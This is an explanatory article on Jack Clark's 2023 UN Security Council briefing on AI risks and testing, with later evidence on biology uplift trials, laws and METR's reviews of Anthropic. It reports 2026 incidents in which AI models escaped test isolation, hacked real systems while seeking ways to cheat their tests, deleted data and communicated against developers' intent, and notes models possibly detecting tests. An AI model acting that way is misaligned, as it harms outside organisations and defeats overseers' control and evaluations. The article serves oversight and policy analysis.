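# Jack Clark's briefing to the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, July 2023

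## The meeting of 18 July 2023 and how Clark came to speak

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom called the meeting, and James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, was one of the three invited speakers. He told the Council that AI could threaten peace because people could misuse it, because its makers could not foresee how it would behave, and because a few companies controlled its development. He wanted governments to learn to test AI systems.

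### What a briefing can decide

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Of its 15 members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution can bind countries that had no part in making it. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member.

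The Council does not use that power in a briefing. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council's work, describes a briefing as a public meeting at which UN officials or invited speakers address the members, who then make statements. The Council votes on resolutions and issues formal statements at a different kind of meeting, called an adoption, so Clark could only try to persuade the 15 member governments. No adoption was expected to follow his briefing, as the entry on AI in Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) included the line "No outcome is anticipated."

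Britain chose the meeting's subject. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. Much of each month's programme is routine, such as regular reports and mandate renewals, but the president usually adds a few events it thinks important after consulting the other members, who sometimes object. Britain held the presidency in July 2023 and used it for high-level meetings on Ukraine, sexual violence in conflict and AI.

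### What Britain wanted

James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in a 27 June interview that the aim was a serious discussion of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how countries could cooperate to make it safe (PassBlue, *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023). Ambassador Barbara Woodward gave examples of both a few days later, at a press conference summarised in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*. She thought AI might help close the gap between rich and poor countries, but she also asked reporters to imagine unregulated autonomous weapons, or AI in control of nuclear weapons.

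The fullest statement is the concept note, a short paper in which a presidency sets out what it wants the other members to discuss. Woodward (2023) circulated it in *Letter dated 14 July 2023*, four days before the meeting. The note is more concrete about the opportunities than the risks. Britain suggested that AI could monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate, help enforce sanctions and let mediators consult large groups of people in their own dialects. One example, Project Jetson, was already in use by the UN refugee agency, which tries to forecast with it where people will have to flee.

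Britain also listed what it called "AI frontier risks", meaning risks from capabilities that the latest advances had made possible. ("Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.) These risks included biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. Britain mentioned the warnings of "many leading experts" that more general AI, which nobody had yet built, could endanger humanity. Separate paragraphs covered military use, faked video and audio, and the danger that attackers might hijack unsecured AI systems.

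The note closed with three questions: how Council members could promote the safe development of AI while keeping its benefits for poorer countries; how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and what precautions that would need; and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would make conflicts worse. None of these was about who owns the technology, and the concentration of AI in a few companies does not appear among the risks. Britain had already listed misuse as a risk before Clark spoke, and he added corporate control.

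The meeting also served a wider British campaign. In March the government had published a white paper on AI regulation, which relied largely on applying existing rules sector by sector. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn, where countries would discuss the risks and how to reduce them together. The UK Government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, a press release from the day of the meeting, linked the two events and promoted Britain's AI sector, with more than 50,000 jobs, and a new expert taskforce with an initial £100 million. Cleverly also advertised the summit in his statement to the Council. Britain had real concerns about AI and also wanted to be the country that brought the others together, and both motives appear side by side in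 its documents from that month.

### In what sense it was the first

The meeting was the Council's first formal one on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview from the day before. Cleverly called it the Council's "first-ever discussion" of AI, which is too strong. In May 2021 China, with Kenya and Mexico, had organised an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies and their effect on peace and security. Members can arrange these informal meetings outside the Council's official proceedings. Formal meetings followed on cybersecurity in June 2021, technology in peacekeeping that August, and technology and security in May 2022. AI had come up in some of these, but none was devoted to it.

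### Clark and Anthropic in 2023

Clark was a journalist before he worked in AI. His personal website lists *The Register*, a technology news site, and *Bloomberg Businessweek* among the publications he wrote for, on subjects that included AI research and distributed systems (many computers working as one). *Jack Clark*, a profile from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes him as "the world's only neural network reporter" during his time at Bloomberg. Neural networks are the technique behind today's AI systems, and the description jokes that hardly any newsroom then thought them worth a full-time post.

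He then became policy director at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and left to help found Anthropic. Throughout, he wrote *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research and policy. It had more than 25,000 readers in 2022, according to OECD's *Jack Clark*, and over 100,000 by 2026, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. By the time he addressed the Council, he had spent years explaining AI to officials. According to the 2022 profile, he co-chaired a working group on how to define and classify AI systems at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and was an expert member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body.

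Anthropic, founded in 2021, sold a chatbot called Claude. Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, described the company as the developer of Claude 2, a recent competitor to ChatGPT. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. In *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), from that October, Anthropic presented safety research as an important part of its mission.

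Clark was still not a neutral witness, because any rules on testing would apply to Anthropic's own product and to its rivals'. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), that day's Associated Press report as carried by ClickOrlando, included the view of sceptics that regulation could favour rich early movers because smaller firms would struggle with the cost of complying. The report named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic stood to gain in the same way, since its chatbot Claude was already on the market. Clark did not hide the connection, and in his speech he listed Claude with ChatGPT and Google's Bard as systems that "corporate interests" were developing.

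### The invitation

It is unclear why Britain picked Anthropic. In late June Kariuki mentioned only "two AI experts". On 2 July Security Council Report expected them to be Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July, the date of Woodward's letter, the two experts were Jack Clark and Yi Zeng.

Neither Britain nor Anthropic appears to have published a reason for the choice or for the change. The only explanation in the British press release is the phrase "leading AI company". Clark wrote afterwards that the invitation was an honour and a sign that AI had gone from a policy "backwater" to a concern of the major powers. That would explain why the Council wanted to hear from someone in AI, but hardly why that person was Clark. A lack of availability at Google DeepMind and a British preference for Anthropic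 would explain the switch equally well.

Both line-ups paired someone from a leading Western AI developer with a prominent figure in Chinese AI, which suggests that Britain had decided on the kind of panel before it settled the names. Zeng was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and co-directed a China-UK research centre on AI ethics, a post that Britain mentioned in its press release. Britain had written in the concept note that the Council could offer a platform to "civil society experts", but of the two experts it invited, Clark helped to run an AI company and Zeng worked for a state academy.

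António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first, then Clark, then Zeng. Clark and Zeng spoke by video link to the Council chamber in New York.

### Two texts of one speech

The speech has two main versions. Clark published one on his website as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, with a note that it differs by about 20 words from what he said aloud and that nothing of substance changed. The other is the official verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The two versions differ by more than 20 words, and in four places the difference affects the argument.

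| Passage | Clark's published text | UN Security Council record |
|---|---|---|
| How well people understand AI | "we do not fully understand these systems" | "we do not understand its systems" |
| How much testing matters | "the most useful thing we can work on" | "a useful thing that we can do" |
| Public money for testing | governments should "find ways to invest in better ways of testing" | countries rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest" |
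| The closing warning | "regulatory capture, compromising global security, and handing over the future" | "regulatory capture compromising global security and handing over the future" |

A third version helps to sort these out. Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting* includes an unofficial, machine-made transcript that is full of errors (ChatGPT appears as "CHET-GPT"), but no editor tidied its wording. The UN's reporters clearly did tidy theirs. In the machine transcript, Zeng calls it "very funny" that chatbots say "I think", while the official record has "strange".

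The word "fully" is also missing from the machine transcript, so Clark very probably left it out when he spoke. That makes the spoken claim the stronger one, because "fully" would have left room for engineers to understand a good deal about the system.

The official record of Clark's remarks on testing seems less reliable than the machine transcript. The official record has "a useful thing", but the machine transcript has "the useful things we can do", and the Associated Press reporter also took Clark to be naming the most useful things, so the official wording probably understates his point. The official record is more clearly wrong about investment. In the machine transcript, Clark tells the Council that governments "should invest in this area", which agrees with his published text. The UN's reporters turned this request for public money, one of his few definite requests, into a remark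 about why countries test AI.

Clark's closing warning can be read in two ways, depending on its commas. With them, he listed three things that could go wrong if governments failed to invest in testing: regulatory capture (rules coming to serve the industry they are meant to govern), damage to global security, and a future in the hands of a few companies. Without them, capture is the single danger and the other two are its results, which makes a captured regulator a security threat in its own right. The Associated Press printed the sentence without the comma after "capture". The machine transcript includes that comma, but software chose its punctuation. UN Web TV's *Artificial Intelligence*, the full video of a little over two hours, is good evidence for the words but poor evidence for the commas, since a speaker may pause anywhere. Clark chose to publish the version with the list of three,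 so it is the safer guide to what he meant.

The following sections quote the speech from the official UN record of the meeting and include Clark's published wording where the two differ in meaning.

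## The dangers Clark described: misuse, unpredictability and control by a few companies

Clark began with research published a decade earlier by DeepMind, then an independent company in London, on an AI system that learned to play old Atari games such as *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out moves and learns to favour those that raise its score. Clark told the Council that by 2023 the same techniques could be used to beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in a fusion reactor and help design computer chips. He said image recognition had gone from crude experiments to inspecting factory goods and analysing satellite pictures. He expected these trends to continue.

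He also expected companies to stay in charge of AI systems, because companies had the computers, the data and the money. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which he had co-written, provided the evidence for this. About ten years before that paper, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI systems of its day, on a single desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, cost an estimated several million. The computing power behind the biggest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and the universities' share of those experiments had fallen sharply.

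Cost alone does not explain why governments stayed out, though. The same paper noted that the Large Hadron Collider, a publicly funded physics machine, cost $5 billion, so a state could easily have paid for a leading AI system at 2022 prices. Clark's forecast was partly a guess about what governments would choose to do, and it has held up so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 laboratory trial that used AI models (the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT) selected by their scores on biology tests. All of them came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

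Clark treated misuse and unpredictability as qualities of AI systems, and control by a few companies as a weakness in how the world builds them.

### Misuse and the example of biology

Clark gave one example of misuse, saying that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. He did not say how likely this was or who might try it. Researchers have since put much of their effort into the narrower question of how much AI helps someone with no training make such weapons.

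AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices, who worked either with several AI models or with the internet alone, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Answers with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, and the novices with AI beat them on three, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

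In a real laboratory, most of that advantage disappeared. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with AI or with the internet only. For eight weeks, without a teacher, they attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

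That was a surprise, because the models had done so well on written tests. One of the trial's researchers noted, in reflections published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the trial does not rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

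One explanation for the poor results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another, which is that the AI models frequently gave wrong advice. In one task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently asked for the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which made lack of practical skill look like the obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, a respectable rate for beginners. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current system.

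In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) went further, arguing that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that also took part in the on-screen study, so they carry less weight than independent confirmation would.

Companies have meanwhile added safeguards. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model a stricter safety level in 2025, partly because novices in its own trials had received notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. Its most recent models restrict biology answers that people could misuse. It is less clear how well such limits work. In the on-screen study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but the study used models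 from 2025 or earlier. Researchers from several universities warned in 2026 that makers of specialised biology models often released them without even basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

The first reports of actual attempts are recent. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Such experiments can also serve public health, and Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to establish. It did not take the cases as a sign of an imminent threat, but it was more concerned that research programmes associated with "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls. Researchers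 in these programmes may already have laboratories and training, so trials with novices are a poor measure of how much AI helps them.

The evidence supports Clark's modest claim. AI now gives untrained people biological knowledge that used to require an expert, but no one has yet proved that it has brought any of them close to a weapon.

### Engines without a science of combustion

On unpredictability, Clark told the Council that developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". A technology can work without a theory to explain it, but its failures are then hard to foresee. People built useful steam engines long before physicists could explain them properly, and boilers exploded for decades.

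He drew two consequences from this. After a system's release, people find uses for it that its developers did not anticipate, some of them harmful. The system may also have faults that nobody noticed during development, and these can do damage even if every user means well.

Ganguli and colleagues gave evidence for both ideas in their 2022 paper. A language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers make the model larger and train it with more data and computing power, but particular abilities can arrive much more suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Some of the suddenness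 may come from how the test is scored, since giving no credit for a nearly correct sum can make steady improvement look like a jump. Even so, a developer who looked only at the smaller models would not have expected the largest one to be able to add three-digit numbers.

The paper's example of an unforeseen use is *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that they could steer it to any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The researchers also asked a language model not designed for the task to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and it had similar racial biases. The researchers opposed any such use and chose it to show how a harmful ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. As an example of faults discovered after release, they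 cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful messages.

Clark did not mention the paper's explanation of why companies release systems they understand so poorly. Average performance improves so reliably as models grow that a company can estimate the gain from a larger model and invest with confidence, even though it cannot predict which particular abilities the model will have.

### The break-ins of 2026

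The most serious test of Clark's warning came in 2026, when AI models from two American companies broke into real computer systems during evaluations of their hacking ability.

In the larger incident, in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that each work on a task with little supervision) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. No person had told them to attack the company. They were looking for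 ways to cheat on their test, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Anthropic found four smaller incidents. It had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model put malicious software on a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. Another downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A third broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

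These incidents were rare. Anthropic found the first three in a review of 141,006 test runs, and a later search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe as the four. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and called the behavior misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had seen milder forms before and did not consider this a new kind of problem, but it had not detected anything so severe in its checks before release.

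Clark's description fits these events in the most important respect, because the developers did not foresee what their systems would do and could not fully explain it afterwards. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and found none. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named several contributing factors, including unsolvable test questions and training that had rewarded cheating.

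In other respects, the incidents do not match Clark's description well. He had warned of "subtle problems" that would appear once a system was in use. These problems were conspicuous, and they happened in tests, before customers were involved or with models that OpenAI never intended to sell. Ordinary human mistakes also played a part. Anthropic's test environment should not have been online, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, weeks before the attack, but the people who later handled the security response were not made aware of its significance. Isolating a system does not require understanding how it works, and better isolation would probably have prevented the damage, though not the behaviour that caused it.

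Some critics doubted the companies' motives. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement publicity first and an admission of fault second. That may be fair about its tone, because a model that is dangerous is also impressive. But the break-in was real, and Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it used OpenAI's models for free and let the company remove confidential details.

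### AI as labour for sale

Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that was getting cheaper and more capable, and that companies could sell "at the speed of a computer". He argued that whoever sells a substitute for human work gains influence as more people buy it, which would give AI companies "immense political leverage". He said that anyone with enough money and data could now easily create an "artificial expert" in a given field, and that governments would have to decide who could make, sell or use such experts and which kinds to allow.

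In the preface to his published text, Clark went further on the concentration of power than he did before the Council. He wrote that many people in AI policy put safety ahead of this problem, but he thought the two were linked. Even if developers fully solved safety, he argued, failing to solve the concentration of power would make society so unstable that solving safety might not mean much. He acknowledged that some people found this view controversial and promised to write more about it. The reasoning is presumably that a perfectly reliable AI system does what its owner wants, so it makes a powerful owner more powerful. But he does not explain in the preface why instability must follow, or how many companies would be enough to avoid it.

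The labour analogy still holds in some ways. Anthropic's models worked on their hacking tests for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch. Some of OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses while others coordinated, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. This looks more like a workforce than a tool. The biology results are also relevant to Clark's phrase "a substitute or augmentation for human labour". If a model often does better alone than with a novice in charge, it is closer to a substitute, at least for written problems.

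The comparison with human workers is weaker for physical tasks, as the laboratory trial showed, and it fails on responsibility. Human workers can refuse an order, and they can go to prison for a break-in. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that what the agents did would have been a crime if a human had done it. Hutchins pointed out that the law on hacking depends on whether someone acted knowingly, which is hard to apply when no person chose the target. An employer who hires 700 people also gets 700 different characters, some of whom would probably have reported the plan, whereas hundreds of copies of one or two models can all have the same bad tendency.

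Clark offered no evidence for the step from sales to political influence. There is better evidence that a few companies make decisions that affect everyone else. Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that the race between AI developers was "the product of choices" by the companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He was rejecting their argument that competition leaves them no way to slow down. If he is right, a handful of executives set the pace of the technology. The companies' argument is hardly more reassuring, because it implies that nobody sets the pace.

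### Government programmes and downloadable models

Jerome Glenn, who wrote up the 2023 meeting for the Millennium Project, a research group on the future, objected that no speaker had mentioned state AI programmes, "as if just the private sector was the only developer of AI". The criticism applies to Clark, who mentioned military simulations and state security but named only companies as developers. One of his examples was AI beating military pilots in simulators. The best-known case came in a 2020 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Clark was right that companies did the development, since a small company built the winning system, but it was working on a task set by the government.

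The omission matters because Clark presented governments as a check on corporate power. Governments also want AI for their armies and intelligence services, and the state-linked biology research that Anthropic reported suggests that some of them might misuse it. Moving control of AI from companies to states would reduce corporate power but might concentrate power in governments.

Open-weight models complicate Clark's account of control by a few companies. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so anyone can download and run the model. In 2022 the largest free language models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, and companies' own models were ten to a hundred times bigger. The gap in ability has since narrowed considerably. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon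 have comparable capabilities. OpenAI has some interest in presenting the danger as one that the whole industry shares, but if the prediction is correct, a few companies cannot keep the artificial experts Clark described to themselves.

This weakens a seller's hold, because customers can turn to a free model if a company raises its prices or cuts them off. It has less effect on who can build a leading model, since training one still takes the computers, data and money that Clark listed. It also makes misuse harder to prevent. Anthropic can restrict biology questions and close a suspicious account, but nobody can do either to a copy on a stranger's computer. Clark did not tell the Council that a remedy for concentrated power could make misuse worse, although he had acknowledged in a footnote to his 2022 paper that giving more people access to serious computing power could increase some risks.

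## Clark's proposal: governments that can test AI systems

Clark proposed testing as the answer to misuse, unpredictability and corporate control. He wanted governments to pay for better evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, how people could misuse it and how it fails. In 2023 nobody had agreed on how to test the most capable systems. He argued that without agreed tests, governments struggle to write enforceable rules because they cannot check whether a company has complied. Without such rules, companies need not reveal what they know, and they keep what Clark called an "information advantage" over officials, which invites regulatory capture. He concluded that regulation should begin with measurement, and predicted that any approach built on "grand policy ideas" without it would fail.

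He compared this with the way people qualify for critical jobs, asking why AI should not be rigorously evaluated as emergency workers and soldiers are. The comparison is good in one respect, because governments can test AI without waiting for a science of it, just as examiners can test a paramedic without a theory of the brain. But an examiner can assume that a paramedic will be much the same a month after passing, while a company may change its model in that time. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might be aware of being tested more often than it believed.

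Clark said there were no standards "or even best practices" for testing frontier systems, moments after praising the Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US government's standards agency. The two statements are compatible because the framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and general. It calls for organisations to measure their risks but doesn't specify which tests to run on a model like GPT-4 or which results should worry them. METR, then part of another research group, had already tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release, but Clark could fairly say that no method had become a standard.

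### The 2021 version

Clark had made much of this argument two years earlier. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to track AI as routinely as they track inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge University, and Clark was already at Anthropic. They predicted that, if governments did nothing, new AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

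This explains how an information advantage turns into regulatory capture, which Clark did not do in the speech. If officials cannot measure a system themselves, they have to rely on the industry's measurements, along with its view of what is dangerous and what a precaution should cost. The resulting rules will suit the industry even if nobody has lied. Whittlestone and Clark warn more bluntly that companies could end up marking their own work.

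Their best example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant disparities and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

The 2021 proposal's approach to access has aged badly. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine products on the market with no more access than an ordinary customer, and said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access. Some of the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were never meant for sale, so someone with a customer's account could not have tested them. Clark did not tell the Council how much access government testers should have.

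### Ownership and legal power

Clark opened his speech by asking governments to make the development of powerful AI "a shared endeavour across all parts of society". Testing does not make it shared, because a company whose model passes every test still decides what to build next, when to sell it and what to do with the profits. In his own analogy with labour, testing is like examining workers, which does not change who employs them. Public laboratories or stronger competition law would have come closer to a shared endeavour, but he proposed neither. In 2021 he and Whittlestone had at least suggested that governments fund some researchers to run experiments at the largest scale if costs rose ten- or a hundredfold.

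A measurement also does not force anyone to act. Paramedics must pass their examinations because the bodies that examine them can refuse them a licence. Clark wanted accountability, but he did not say who should be able to stop the sale of an AI system that failed a test.

Publicity can lead companies to fix some faults, as IBM's response to Gender Shades suggests. Whittlestone and Clark hoped to use it systematically, through public rankings of the fairest systems. Publicity probably works best for faults that embarrass a company in front of its customers and that it can afford to fix. A company has less reason to withdraw its most profitable model because of a danger to strangers, particularly if a competitor is about to release something similar.

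Clark's sequence of testing before regulation is also open to question, because governments can impose some duties before anyone has agreed on good tests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, with whistleblower protection for employees. Without such measures, officials might not know that a dangerous model exists. The paper also acknowledges that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often miss important capabilities. Waiting for reliable measurements could therefore delay regulation for a long time, which would benefit AI companies. Clark's position is easier to defend if he meant only that a rule about a particular danger needs some way to detect that danger.

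### Who gains from rules on testing

Sceptics in a 2023 report carried by ClickOrlando worried that compliance costs favour rich early movers. That worry applies to testing, because much of a test's cost is the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Anthropic already tested its models, so a legal duty to test would have added less to its costs than to a newcomer's. A company that helps design the tests can also steer them towards dangers it already handles well.

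The best reply is that the effect depends on who runs the tests and who has to take them. Clark asked governments to invest in testing, and publicly funded tests cost small companies little. Lawmakers can also limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers. Without public tests, each company would keep grading itself, which also suits the established companies well.

This answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about influence. Governments that want to test frontier models need the companies' cooperation and often their former employees, so they are likely to absorb some of the industry's outlook. Clark's interest in the proposal is a reason to look at what Anthropic supports when public oversight could work against the company, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

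### What governments built

On 21 July 2023, three days after the briefing, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement came too soon after Clark's speech to have resulted from it. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They chose their own tests and faced no set penalty for breaking these commitments.

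Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test AI systems in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, grew out of the taskforce that Britain had advertised on the day of the Council meeting. The American one is part of NIST and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. Neither began with a legal power to demand a company's model, so both relied on agreements with developers.

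The British institute has since done what Clark asked for. In 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. A government had found a serious fault in a leading model and told the public, but the incident also showed that governments can make the same mistakes as companies when they test dangerous systems. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed.

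Laws came later and differ mainly in what an official can do with a bad result.

| Law | Main duty for the largest developers | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026) | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines |
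| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, disclose risk assessments and report critical incidents | Seek fines for breaches, but not block a release |

New York has passed a law similar to California's, due to take effect in January 2027. Of these laws, only the EU's lets officials go from testing a system to making an enforceable decision about it, as Clark's argument requires. California's relies mainly on disclosure, though it also covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state.

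### From evidence to decision: METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a private non-profit, examined Anthropic more closely than any outsider had before. It lists the British institute as a partner, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The companies it evaluates also give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR reviews them. In May, METR (2026) found that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. The next report, in August, led to three reviews.

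In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

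The two November reviews were about AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, a company's abilities can grow faster than outsiders can assess them. Evaluators spent eleven weeks with Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and they interviewed staff. Markus Brinsa, a business consultant, noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

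Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed, also with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

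Readers cannot check most of this because, although METR was free to state its main conclusions, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

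Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence of withholding them from the public, because a faster race would add to the danger METR was studying. It is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government, since officials with a legal right of access and a duty of secrecy could read them without passing them to competitors. This is probably the best argument for Clark's proposal to emerge from the affair.

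A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives an example of the information advantage. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa pointed out, the company considered an overall figure above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

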